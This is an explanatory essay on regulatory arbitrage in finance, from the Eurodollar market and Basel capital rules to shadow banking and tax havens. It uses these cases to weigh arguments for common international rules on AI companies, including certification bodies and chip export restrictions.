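# Regulatory arbitrage in finance as an analogy for AI companies' choice of jurisdiction

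## The Eurodollar market: how dollar banking moved to London

Regulatory arbitrage means changing the place or legal form of an activity, but not its substance, so that a lighter rule applies. Banks have done this for decades, and some writers on AI policy expect AI companies to do the same. They argue that an AI developer can escape its regulator by moving its data centres or headquarters, just as a bank could by moving its books abroad, so governments should agree on common rules.

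The argument is usually paired with the idea of a race to the bottom, in which governments loosen their rules in turn to attract or keep mobile business. But firms can move without any government loosening its rules. In the Eurodollar market, banks in London and later the Caribbean took over a large part of the world's dollar business, though governments did comparatively little loosening to compete for it.

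### What a Eurodollar is

A Eurodollar is a US dollar deposit held at a bank office outside the United States. It has nothing to do with the euro, and the office need not be in Europe or belong to a foreign bank, so a dollar deposit at the Bahamas branch of a New York bank counts. *Eurodollar banking and currency internationalisation* (He and McCauley, 2012) gives a typical case from the 1970s. A Middle Eastern central bank deposits $10 million with a bank in London, which lends the money to a Brazilian oil importer. The depositor, bank and borrower are all outside the United States, and non-US law governs the contract.

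The payments, though, still run through New York. A London bank that deals in dollars keeps a balance with a bank in the United States and settles through it. *Offshore markets for the domestic currency* (He and McCauley, 2010) points out that the US authorities never obstructed these payments, even while they were restricting the export of capital. The market therefore depended throughout on access to American banks. Washington could have cut off that access but chose not to.

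### Why London was cheaper

Regulation Q, a Federal Reserve rule from the 1930s, capped the interest that banks in the United States could pay on deposits. Banks also had to keep a fraction of their deposits at the Federal Reserve as reserves, which earned no interest, and pay premiums for deposit insurance. The Interest Equalization Tax of 1963 taxed Americans who bought foreign securities, which gave foreign companies and governments good reason to borrow dollars in Europe instead. None of these costs fell on a dollar deposit in London. Walter Wriston (2007), a former head of Citibank, blamed Regulation Q in *Dumb Networks and Smart Capital* for starting the market and credited the Bank of England with leaving it alone even while controls on sterling were in force.

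American rules only partly explain how the Eurodollar market began. The historian Catherine Schenk, in *The Origins of the Eurodollar Market in London*, traced the business to Midland Bank, a large British high-street bank, in mid-1955. Midland was short of funds at home, where a cartel kept banks from bidding against one another for ordinary deposits. Dollars from abroad fell outside the cartel, so Midland could get round this British restriction by taking dollar deposits, converting them into sterling, and using the forward exchange market (where traders fix today the price of a later exchange) to lock in the cost of converting them back. *Banking and Eurodollars in Italy in the 1950s* (2022) finds that Italian banks similarly built up foreigners' dollar deposits because Italy's reserve requirement did not apply to those deposits.

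Lighter rules abroad therefore attract business only if the host government lets it in, and the British authorities did so knowingly. Schenk names the regulatory environment as London's main advantage over its competitors. Gary Burn, quoted in *Banking and Eurodollars in Italy in the 1950s*, goes further and sees the market as the work of a British financial elite that wanted an order largely independent of the state.

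### A worked illustration: the price of an unpaid reserve

Suppose a New York bank takes a $100 million deposit at 10% interest and must hold 3% of it in reserves that earn nothing. (The numbers are made up but realistic for the early 1980s.) After a year the bank owes $10 million in interest, but it has had only $97 million to lend, so it must charge 10/97, or about 10.31%, to break even. A London office with the same deposit and no reserve requirement can lend the whole $100 million and break even at 10%.

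The difference is 0.31 of a percentage point, and it decides who gets the loan when large companies compare quotes. On this deposit it comes to about $300,000 a year, which the bank can pass to the borrower as a cheaper loan, pay to the depositor as higher interest, or keep. The general formula, which He and McCauley take from earlier work on the market, adds in the insurance premium:

break-even rate = (deposit rate + insurance premium) / (1 − reserve ratio)

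Because the reserve earns no interest, the rule costs banks more when interest rates rise, even if the rule itself doesn't change. With rates at 4%, the same 3% reserve costs only about 0.12 of a percentage point. The reserve hardly mattered when rates were low, but it became a serious reason to leave in 1979–82, when American interest rates were very high. Money market funds shifted quickly into offshore deposits during those years.

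### How much moved

The market grew from $60 billion in 1970 to $400 billion in 1977, net of lending between banks, according to *Financial globalization as positive integration* (Braun, Krampf and Murau, 2020). American banks moved much of this business abroad themselves. In *Regulate the Euromarket* (1980), Jim Leach, then a Republican congressman on the House banking subcommittee, counted eight US banks with foreign branches in 1960, holding $3.5 billion in assets abroad. By early 1979 there were more than 130, with $306 billion. Leach put the net size of the market at only $300 billion, less than Braun and colleagues' figure for 1977, so the market's size is uncertain, though it clearly grew.

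The offshore share of all dollar banking is perhaps a better measure. At the end of 1974, according to He and McCauley, offshore offices held 9% of the world's dollar claims on borrowers other than banks. That share had passed a third before the financial crisis of 2007–09, though part of the rise occurred because the data included the Caribbean centres only from the end of 1983.

Some of this business was pure regulatory arbitrage, because the customers and bankers stayed where they were and only the booking moved offshore. When Americans deposited dollars offshore and other Americans borrowed them back, the offshore office was typically a Caribbean branch, in Nassau or the Cayman Islands, whose assets and liabilities bankers in New York controlled.

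### Was it really the rules?

The best evidence that banks and depositors went offshore to escape the cost of American rules comes from interest rates. If that was their motive, the extra interest on an offshore deposit should be about equal to that cost. For most of the 1980s, He and McCauley report, it roughly matched the cost of reserve requirements plus deposit insurance. The fit is weaker in the market's early years, when the extra interest also reflected a feeling that dollars held abroad were riskier.

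The oldest alternative explanation is fear of seizure. *Unintentionally Co-creating the International Financial System* recounts that the first Eurodollar deposits reportedly came from two Soviet-owned banks, the Moscow Narodny Bank in London and the Banque Commerciale pour l'Europe du Nord in Paris. A Soviet bank in the 1950s had an obvious reason to keep its dollars where Washington could not easily freeze them, whatever interest they earned. This motive seems to have outlasted the Cold War. At the end of 2008, central banks and other official holders kept about 62% of their dollar bank deposits outside the United States. Nearly nine-tenths of that offshore money was in non-American banks, even though the London branch of an American bank would have been enough to avoid a reserve requirement.

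Some customers also find London more convenient than New York because of its language, accounting standards and office hours, and some prefer not to have all their dollars depend on one country's systems. After the attacks of September 2001 interrupted trading in US government bonds, central banks that kept such bonds in European depositories could still use them.

Much dollar banking stayed offshore after the American rules ended, which suggests that the rules were not the only reason for the market. In 1990 the Federal Reserve cut its reserve requirement on large deposits to zero. The offshore share stopped growing during the 1990s but rose again in the 2000s. At the end of 2008, non-bank depositors from outside the United States still held about three-quarters of their dollar deposits offshore.

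Arbitrage still explains part of the later rise, though it exploited a different rule. American banks had to meet a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, but European banks did not, so they could hold assets worth 30 or 40 times their capital as long as those assets counted as low-risk. Many of them borrowed dollars from American money market funds and put them into American mortgage securities through offices outside the United States, and He and McCauley interpret the growth of these round trips as another case of regulatory arbitrage. Still, most Eurodollar business over the decades was between non-Americans, for whom New York had never been the only natural place to bank. The rules seem to have determined how fast the market grew and what interest it paid, but they explain much less well why it stayed offshore. A government that removes whatever caused business to leave should therefore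 not count on it coming back.

Another objection to describing this move as an escape is that it leaves out how much governments helped. *States and the Reemergence of Global Finance* (Eric Helleiner, 1994) treats the opening of finance as a decision by states, above all Britain and the United States. Braun and colleagues add evidence from the archives of the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, where central bankers meet. In 1971 those central bankers calculated that their own deposits made up about 20% of the net Eurocurrency market (Eurodollars plus other currencies held offshore). In September 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed, they announced that means were available to lend to the market in an emergency, and banks took this as a promise of rescue. Eurodollar banking still had the protection of central banks even though it was outside American reserve requirements.

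### The common rules that failed

Central bankers had tried to regulate the market before they promised to support it. A committee of the Group of Ten, the main industrial countries, began studying it in 1971, worried that it was feeding inflation and weakening each country's control over its own credit. By September 1972 there were two plans. The German Bundesbank wanted all the major countries to impose restrictions that would make the market less attractive, and the Bank of Italy proposed a regulated zone within the European Common Market, with reserve requirements at its border. The Bank of England resisted, although one of its internal memos described the plans as "an entirely coherent framework". London hosted the market, and Braun and colleagues find the Bank's answers to the committee conspicuously in line with British interests. The market's opponents could not prove that it did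 the harm they feared, and in February 1973 the committee dropped both plans. The oil shock that October gave governments a reason to want the market, because someone had to lend the oil exporters' surplus dollars to the countries that could no longer pay for oil.

In October 1978, with the dollar falling, the Federal Reserve raised the reserve requirement on large domestic deposits by two percentage points. It said this would push banks to borrow abroad, which it hoped would raise demand for dollars. But a reserve requirement does little to restrain credit if banks can avoid it by booking deposits in London, so at the end of the decade the Federal Reserve and the Treasury asked other central banks to consider reserve requirements on Eurocurrency deposits everywhere.

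A reserve requirement on offshore dollars would work only if other major central banks agreed to it, for two reasons. Leach, who wanted such a rule, argued that if only American banks had to hold reserves, their foreign competitors would take the business. Depositors could also avoid the rule by using other currencies. If it covered offshore dollars but not offshore yen, a depositor could hold yen and sell them forward for dollars, which amounts to a dollar deposit without the reserve. As long as money moved freely between currencies, the rule had to cover every major one, and that required the agreement of every major central bank.

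They did not. Robert Carswell, a former Deputy Secretary of the Treasury, recalled in *Influence of International Banking on Bank Regulation in the United States* (1981) that the United States put forward a discussion paper and two committees went to work, but that there was "little enthusiasm for the idea in Europe". He did not say which countries objected. Britain is the most likely, because it had the most business to lose and had blocked the plans of 1973, but that is an inference. Resistance within the United States is better documented. *Protecting capital from itself* (Hawley, 1984) describes a conflict between the US government and the large American banks it was trying to regulate, partly over what the banks' own interests were. The banks would have benefited from a steadier market, but they also benefited from the freedom they already had.

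The United States then acted on its own. Under a law passed in March 1980, the Federal Reserve set a 3% reserve requirement on some flows of offshore dollars back into the country, including loans that foreign branches of American banks made to US residents. The Federal Reserve could enforce this rule abroad against American banks because it could demand their branches' books. Foreign banks did not hand over the same data. They booked loans to American companies offshore, free of the reserve requirement, and in the 1980s they took half or more of the US corporate loan market, though the requirement cost so little that avoiding it can hardly have been the only reason.

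The other step was a concession to banks that wanted to do this business from the United States. The Federal Reserve Board's *Board seeks public comment on proposals to amend regulations respecting reserve requirements* (1980), a press release of 16 December, opened the way to International Banking Facilities, which began in 1981. Each is a separate set of accounts on the books of a bank in the United States, exempt from reserve requirements and insurance premiums and open only to business with foreigners. A New York bank could now book at home the foreign business it had been booking in the Caribbean. This is the closest the Eurodollar story comes to a race to the bottom, because the United States, having failed to bring London up to its own standard, adopted London's for part of the business. The race was short because Britain had no reserve rule on these deposits left to cut. Foreign competition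 also did not cause all the American loosening of those years. Carswell attributed the end of the domestic interest ceilings to small savers' anger at earning 5.5% from banks while everyone else paid 15%.

### The common rule that succeeded

Eight years later the same countries did agree on a common rule, this time about capital. A capital requirement sets the share of a bank's assets that must be funded by its owners' money rather than by borrowing, so that the owners take the first losses. Leach had complained in 1980 that the ten US banks most active in foreign lending had capital of only 3.6% of assets. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not service its debts, much of Latin America followed, and the banks' low capital became a public concern. In 1983 Congress told the regulators to set minimum capital levels and to press other governments to do the same. American banks objected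 that Japanese competitors with less capital would undercut them.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of bank supervisors from the main industrial countries, was set up after the Herstatt bank failed in 1974. Its talks on a common capital standard moved slowly until January 1987, when the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England announced that they had agreed on one between themselves. This was a change for the Bank of England, which had helped to defeat the plans of 1973. The two central banks supervised the two financial centres that no large international bank could do without, so foreign banks faced having to meet the Anglo-American standard if they wanted to operate there. Japan agreed to terms within the year, and the committee issued the Basel accord in July 1988.

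The accord required internationally active banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Loans to companies counted in full, so $100 million of them required $8 million of capital. Home mortgages counted at half their value, and loans to the governments of rich countries generally counted at zero. The committee has no legal power to impose its standards. Its members agree on a standard by consensus and publish it, and each country then writes it into its own law or regulations, with some room to vary the details. More than a hundred countries eventually adopted the 1988 standard, though most of them had no seat on the committee.

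Political scientists disagree about what kind of success this was. Ethan Kapstein argues in *Between Power and Purpose* (1992) that shared purpose and power both mattered. Supervisors had come to agree that weak banks in one country endangered banks in others, and that no regulator could raise standards alone without handicapping its own banks. Britain and the United States then used their market power to turn this shared view into a rule. On this reading, the pressure helped produce a safer system that benefited everyone.

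Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors, in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), doubt that there was a shared gain. In their account, American politicians faced voters who resented rescuing banks and banks that did not want to pay for stricter rules. An international standard eased the problem by putting part of the cost on foreign competitors, above all the Japanese. Japan signed because being shut out of New York and London would have been worse, so its agreement does not show that it was better off than before the talks began.

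The two accounts agree on how the holdouts were persuaded to accept the capital standard in 1988, and this is the biggest difference from 1980. In 1980 a country could refuse the reserve requirement and keep its Eurodollar business without penalty, whereas refusing the capital standard in 1988 put its banks' place in New York and London at risk.

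## Shadow banks and tax havens: what partial and common rules achieved

The 1988 capital standard made it harder for banks to gain an advantage from a home country with low capital requirements. But the amount of capital a bank needed depended on the legal form in which it took a risk, so banks could hold less capital by changing that form. By 2007 they were carrying the risk on hundreds of billions of dollars of loans and securities this way, with very little capital behind them. This was part of shadow banking, which is bank-like lending and funding by entities outside bank regulation. Official bodies now call it non-bank financial intermediation.

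### How banks kept the risk without the capital

Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied the off-balance-sheet vehicles that banks used, known as conduits. A conduit worked like this:

1. A bank set up a separate company whose only purpose was to buy and hold loans, or securities backed by loans. These typically ran for three to five years.
2. The company paid for them by selling short-term debt called asset-backed commercial paper, mostly to money market funds. The paper usually fell due within 30 days, and the company repaid each batch by selling the next.
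3. The bank promised to pay off the paper if the company could not find new buyers. Because of this promise, the funds considered the paper safe.
4. The bank collected the company's profits or a fee for the guarantee.

The bank's capital requirement depended on the wording of its promise. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to pay even if the loans defaulted, so regulators required as much capital as if it owned them. Under a liquidity guarantee, it had to pay only if the loans were not in default. In theory this covered a temporary shortage of buyers and not bad loans, so regulators required little or no capital. But banks defined default by slow-moving measures, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments, while the paper fell due within weeks. Investors could almost always get their money back before the loans counted as in default.

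Under the American rules before 2004, a liquidity guarantee cut a bank's capital requirement on $100 million of company loans from $8 million to nothing, though the bank would bear nearly the same losses. Afterwards, the guarantee cut the requirement to $800,000.

American banks also sold outsiders notes that absorbed a conduit's expected loss, so that its assets would not count towards the banks' minimum ratio of capital to total assets. These notes came to only about 0.1% of the conduit's assets, so the banks still bore the risk of a large loss.

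The timing of the conduit market's growth suggests that banks set up conduits partly because of the capital rule, and not only because the investments were profitable. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, having hidden debts in similar vehicles. American accounting standard-setters then began a review that could have put conduits back on banks' books, and the market stopped growing for about three years. In July 2004 bank regulators made the favourable capital treatment permanent. Commercial banks' paper with liquidity guarantees then grew from $500 billion that September to $900 billion in July 2007.

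Comparing the two kinds of guarantee gives better evidence. Acharya and his co-authors followed 126 American and European banks with more than $50 billion in assets from 2000 to 2006. On average, a bank's liquidity-guaranteed paper equalled 25% of its equity. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets was one standard deviation lower, that figure was about 10 percentage points higher. They found no such link for credit guarantees, which gave investors almost the same protection but saved the bank no capital.

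Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in conduits as for assets on a bank's own books, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, but they suggest that a regulator could close this gap without waiting for regulators elsewhere. The requirement applied to the bank that gave the guarantee, so moving the conduit abroad would not have avoided it.

The guarantees came due in August 2007, after the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Money market funds stopped renewing the conduits' paper, and the amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. Every investor with a liquidity guarantee was repaid in full. Acharya and colleagues estimate that banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming the conduits' assets lost 5–15% of their value. Citigroup had sponsored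 $93 billion of paper, slightly more than its regulatory capital. A rule shared by all the main banking countries had still allowed arbitrage, because it treated the same risk differently depending on its legal form.

### AIG's London trading unit

American International Group (AIG), an insurer based in New York, took its risks through a different legal form and in a different country. Its trading subsidiary in London sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a debt goes bad and so work much like insurance, though the law did not treat them as such. Many of the buyers were also engaged in arbitrage. According to AIG's annual report for 2007, $379 billion of its $527 billion main swap portfolio helped financial institutions, mostly European, reduce their capital requirements. The swaps that contributed most to AIG's near-failure in 2008 were different ones, on securities backed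 by American mortgages.

*Managing Regulatory Arbitrage* (Riles, 2014) reports that trading by AIG's London unit was largely beyond the reach of American insurance and financial regulators and left American taxpayers exposed for $182 billion, which the government later recovered. But the unit did formally have a supervisor. A European Union directive required foreign financial groups operating in Europe to have a single home-country supervisor for the whole group, and the Office of Thrift Supervision, the American regulator of savings banks, took on that role for AIG. Its director later compared the agency's role to "a gnat on an elephant". The French regulator that had accepted this arrangement later denied having any authority over the London unit. This weakens AIG as evidence for common rules, since a cross-border rule existed but the supervisor it relied on was not up to the task.

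The usual remedy for such gaps is to make the rules the same everywhere. Riles doubts that this can work, partly because countries adopt new rules at different speeds, which opens new gaps in the meantime. When the G20 group of large economies tightened bank rules after 2008, financiers booked transactions through non-banks instead. Riles would rather use conflict of laws, the rules that determine which country's law governs a dispute, to settle how far each regulator's authority extends. This would need no new treaty, but courts usually get involved only after the damage is done.

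### How much lending escapes a stricter rule

Leakage is the part of a rule's intended effect that is undone when activity shifts to firms the rule doesn't cover. British bank regulation provided a good way to measure it. From 1998 to 2007 the Financial Services Authority set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank it regulated, from 8% to 23%, and changed these ratios from time to time. It based them mostly on a bank's organisation and systems, not on how fast its lending was growing, so researchers could treat the changes almost as an experiment.

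*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) used confidential data on 104 regulated banks and 173 branches of foreign banks in Britain. The Financial Services Authority regulated foreign banks' British subsidiaries, which are separate British companies. A branch is legally part of the foreign bank, so the home regulator set its capital requirement, typically at 8%. When the Authority raised a bank's requirement by one percentage point, the growth of that bank's lending to non-financial businesses fell by about 6 to 8 percentage points.

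Foreign branches then took some of the business. For each 1% by which stricter requirements reduced lending growth at the regulated banks, growth at competing branches rose by about 3%. The branches were much smaller, however, with average lending of £0.63 billion against £9.5 billion. Adjusting for size and for the number of lenders gives the leakage:

3.0 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) ≈ 0.33

Foreign branches thus undid about a third of the reduction in lending. Total leakage was probably larger, because companies could also borrow directly from banks abroad or sell bonds. Still, the British rule kept most of its measured effect even though other countries had not adopted it.

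The companion study, *Identifying channels of credit substitution when bank capital requirements are varied* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014), concludes that stopping this arbitrage will require international cooperation. Countries can cooperate without setting identical requirements. Basel III, the version of the capital standard agreed after the financial crisis, includes an extra capital buffer of up to 2.5% that each country can raise during a credit boom. If Britain raises its buffer, other member countries are supposed to make their own banks apply the British rate to their British lending. A foreign branch then loses its advantage in Britain, but its home country can still set a different rate for lending at home.

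Lending can also escape regulation without crossing a border. *Regulation of the Mortgage Market Must Consider Shadow Banks* (Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, 2018), which summarises work by Greg Buchak and three co-authors, reports that non-banks' share of new conforming mortgages in the United States rose from around 25% to almost 60% between 2008 and 2017, as capital requirements for banks tightened. Conforming mortgages are those small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, to buy. Non-banks gained little ground in larger mortgages, because they have no deposits to fund loans they cannot sell.

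A growing market share does not by itself show that regulation was the cause, since many of the new lenders also had better technology. Buchak et al. therefore compared American counties. *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* (Seru, 2019) explains that non-banks gained most where local banks had come under the most regulatory pressure, for instance to build up capital. In the market model in Buchak et al.'s 2018 paper, regulation accounts for roughly 60% of the non-banks' growth and technology for roughly 30%. These figures are shares of that growth, so they cannot be compared directly with the British figure of one third, which is the share of a lending cut that competitors undid.

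*The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2018) finds a similar shift in American corporate loans, where non-banks step in when banks are short of capital. Closing one regulatory gap can also push business into another. In 2010 an American accounting change forced banks to bring many off-balance-sheet assets back onto their books. They took back more than $600 billion in 2011, mostly consumer credit, and tightened their lending. A study that Seru cites found that applications to online peer-to-peer lenders rose by about 25% in areas where more banks were affected.

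The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, counted $256.8 trillion of non-bank financial assets in 2024, or 51% of the world total, across 29 jurisdictions. That figure is a poor measure of arbitrage because it includes pension funds, insurers and ordinary investment funds. The Board's narrower measure, which covers entities whose lending may pose bank-like risks, came to $76.3 trillion, but even this includes much business that never belonged to banks. The Board also reports severe gaps in the data on private credit, the loans that funds and other non-banks make directly to companies.

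### Hidden wealth: from treaties to automatic reporting

A tax haven is a jurisdiction that offers non-residents low tax, secrecy or both. People who hide personal wealth depend on the secrecy. Someone who lives in France owes French tax on the interest from a Swiss account, and escapes it only if the French authorities don't know about the account. Multinational companies depend mostly on the low rate. They arrange for a subsidiary in the haven to earn profits, for example by owning a patent and charging the rest of the group to use it, and they can report those profits openly. Better information for tax authorities can stop people from hiding wealth, but it does little about profits that companies already declare.

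In April 2009 the G20 threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on exchanging tax information. They signed more than 300 by the end of the year. Most of these treaties provided information only on request, so a tax authority had to suspect a particular person before it could ask.

*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) tested whether the treaties brought money home. It used quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements on the deposits that residents of each country held in the banks of 13 havens, from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. It compared deposits before and after a treaty with deposits between pairs of countries that had not signed one. A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11%. Most of that money moved to havens that had no treaty with the depositor's country rather than going home, so the havens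 that complied least gained deposits.

After France and Switzerland strengthened their tax treaty in August 2009, one of France's richest people and her wealth manager were recorded discussing her two undeclared Swiss accounts. According to the Financial Transparency Coalition's *The End of Banking Secrecy?* (2012), the manager thought it too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it back to France, and suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay.

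The deposit figures record only the immediate owner of an account. If a French resident holds a Swiss account through a Panamanian shell company, the money appears to be Panamanian. Part of the measured fall may therefore be money that changed nominal owner but never left the bank.

Automatic reporting let tax authorities learn about people's foreign accounts without suspecting them first. The United States began the change with a 2010 law that imposed a 30% tax on certain payments from America to foreign banks that didn't report their American customers' accounts. As with the capital standard of 1988, holdouts risked losing business in a market they needed. Other governments then built a wider system, the Common Reporting Standard, under which banks identify their foreign customers and tax authorities send the details to the customers' home countries every year. Exchanges began in 2017,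 and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part.

Elisa Casi, Christoph Spengel and Barbara Stage, in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (2020), find that the standard reduced the deposits foreigners held in havens by more than a tenth. They also find signs that some of the money moved to the United States, which has not joined the standard. The United States receives information from other countries under its own law but sends much less back.

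Deposits are only part of offshore wealth. The *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*, from the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, estimates that households' total offshore financial wealth was still about a tenth of world GDP, much the same as a decade earlier. Most of this wealth escaped tax in 2013, but only about a quarter still did in the report's central estimate. The estimate is uncertain because nobody can observe hidden wealth directly, but it implies that evasion fell greatly while the money stayed offshore, where automatic reporting let tax authorities see much of it.

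Nearly every country has joined the standard, but evaders still have alternatives. The United States has stayed out, some banks fail to report customers properly, and the standard was written for financial accounts, so a person can avoid it by buying property abroad.

### Shifted profits and the 15% minimum tax

The Observatory estimates that multinational companies shifted about $1 trillion of profits to havens in 2022, or 35% of the profits they booked outside their home countries. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The European Union, Britain, Japan and others began applying it in 2024.

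Its main device is a top-up tax. Suppose a group's subsidiary books $100 million of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5%. The haven collects $5 million, which leaves the group $10 million short of the minimum. The country where the parent company is based can collect that $10 million. If it does not, a backstop rule lets other countries where the group operates split it according to the staff and physical assets the group has in each.

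The haven can also collect the $10 million itself, through a domestic top-up tax that takes priority over the others. It has good reason to, because the company will owe the money anyway. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for large multinational groups in 2025. A country that stays out of the minimum tax, as designed, loses revenue to the countries that join, whereas a country that refused to join the plans for Eurodollar reserves would have kept the business.

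The tax lets a group exclude a share of its profit based on its payroll and physical assets in a country, so a haven can still tax part of a real factory's profit at less than 15%. The Observatory calculated that this and other exemptions had roughly halved the revenue the tax would raise.

The American exception is larger. The United States never adopted the common rules, and in 2025 the Trump administration rejected them as an intrusion on American taxation. Congress considered retaliatory taxes on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies, but dropped them after the G7 governments agreed to a compromise. In January 2026 the wider set of countries behind the minimum tax agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from both the parent-country top-up and the backstop. Domestic top-up taxes still apply to these groups, so Bermuda can keep taxing their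 Bermudian profits.

The United States has its own minimum tax on American companies' foreign income, but the rate is somewhat below 15% and the calculation pools income from different countries. A company can therefore use high taxes paid in Germany, for example, to offset low taxes in a haven. The common rules prevent this by testing each country separately. A haven without a domestic top-up tax can once again offer American groups a low rate without another country automatically collecting the difference. The participating countries agreed to review the arrangement by 2029.

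## The argument for common AI rules, and the reply from market access

Several writers on AI policy treat the financial cases as a warning. Pieced together from their work, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI work is mobile. A company can train a model in one country, register its headquarters in a second and serve customers in a third.
2. Strict rules cost enough to make moving worthwhile.
3. Some government will offer lighter rules to attract the business.
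4. The harm from a dangerous model can cross borders.
5. So a strict country cannot protect its own people by regulating alone, and governments need common rules.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which studies the companies that rent computing power to AI developers, supports the first and third premises. It argues that if only one country made these companies monitor their customers, both the companies and the customers might move to countries with lighter rules, because the big providers already have data centres in many countries and customers can use them remotely. It also predicts that some states will try to attract this business, as Ireland attracted multinationals with a low corporate tax rate. On the second premise, Tshilidzi Marwala writes in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) that developers who find safety audits too burdensome may move their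 work elsewhere, but he names no developer that has done so.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) supports the fourth premise with the example of models that can help people write cyberweapons or design dangerous chemicals. This premise is a reason for common rules even if no company ever moves, because a model built abroad can do harm whether or not its developer left a stricter country. By the first three premises, strict rules in one country may also push development somewhere less safe.

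### The offshore comparison

*Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) contains the fullest comparison with offshore finance. In its example, a firm wants to swing an election in a neighbouring country with AI-written misinformation and sell the material to one of the parties. The firm's home country forbids this, so a holding company in Bermuda licenses the model from a firm in Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil, and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey.

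Nussbaum also points to shipowners, who register their ships in Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter safety and labour rules. If owners can do this with huge objects that anyone can track, AI models should be even harder to control. The proposed remedies come from the fight against money laundering. Governments would make large technology companies police their customers, as banks must, and investigators would work across borders. Nussbaum warns that this "may not work very well", as it has not worked very well against money laundering.

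The invented firm is closer to organised crime than to the banks that legally booked deposits in Nassau. The firm is also vulnerable because its customer is a political party in the country under attack and can be prosecuted there. Nussbaum concedes that in 2023 the most capable systems mostly belonged to large firms with a lot to lose, but expects models to become smaller and cheaper and to spread to firms with less to lose.

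Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold reach a similar worry from other industries. Their article *AI regulation* (2025) draws on the history of competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing, and describes regulation as a game between a government and companies:

1. The government decides whether to regulate.
2. If it does, each company decides whether to comply or evade.
3. If a company evades, the government either tolerates this or enforces harder, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home.
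4. The company can then leave the market altogether.

A country can therefore end up with no regulation, compliance, partial evasion, or companies withdrawing. Lancieri and his co-authors add other countries to the game, which gives four possible global outcomes. Countries may keep their own rules and tolerate some arbitrage, or agree on common ones. One large market's rules may become the standard everywhere. Rules may also diverge so far that companies have to build separate products or abandon some markets.

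They expect something close to the last of these, with countries insisting on their own rules for things like computing power and training data, and cooperating only when it benefits them. They think common global rules are unlikely in the short to medium term, and that European rules are equally unlikely to become the world's standard.

### Borrowing from the fight against money laundering

Many proposals for common AI rules take the Financial Action Task Force as a model. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It publishes standards, such as requiring banks to identify their customers, and teams of reviewers check each country's laws and whether the authorities enforce them. Countries with serious gaps that promise to fix them go on a public "grey list", while those that don't cooperate go on a "black list". In February 2021 the grey list had nineteen countries, including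 Panama and the Cayman Islands, and the black list had two, Iran and North Korea.

Grey-listing works, if at all, by making foreign banks more cautious, since it doesn't oblige anyone to stop doing business with the listed country. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, followed 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that listing cut the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, put the fall at 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $130–260 million for a country that produces $10 billion a quarter. Their figure is smaller at least partly because they try to separate the effect of the formal listing from adjustments that banks made during the review. Only 40–70% of the lost money came back after a country left the list.

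Earlier studies often found little or no effect, including one of 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007. All of this research measures money flowing through official channels. Lagarda and Verastegui state that their results do not show whether listing reduces money laundering.

Ho and colleagues applied the model to AI by proposing an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor whether they did. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) worked out a more detailed version in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies. Member states would ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them. Aviation already works somewhat like this. The United States can bar a country's airlines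 if that country's oversight falls short of international standards.

Trager and his co-authors would also make enforcing these trade bans a condition of certification. International agreements are usually hard to enforce because each member would rather leave enforcement to the others. Under this proposal, a member that stopped enforcing the bans would lose its certificate, so states would have to act together to avoid enforcing them.

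Refusing chips to uncertified countries is meant to deal with the third premise, that some state will offer lighter rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a state trying to become a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven, and asks why chip-exporting countries would sell it the chips to undercut their own rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would allow AI chip sales only to countries that joined its treaty. Such restrictions could work against a small haven that depends on imported chips, though they would also encourage smuggling and rival chip industries. They would do little if the lighter rules were in the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Lancieri and his co-authors think that is a real possibility, since Washington's turn away from AI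 regulation in 2025 may encourage companies to move there.

Neither organisation existed by late 2026. Trager and his co-authors had hoped a global summit would lead to agreement on the structure of theirs within six months. The first such summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, produced a declaration that the United States and China signed, but it did not create a certifying body. In 2025 the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI, which is closer to another of Ho and colleagues' proposals, a commission that would assess risks without making rules.

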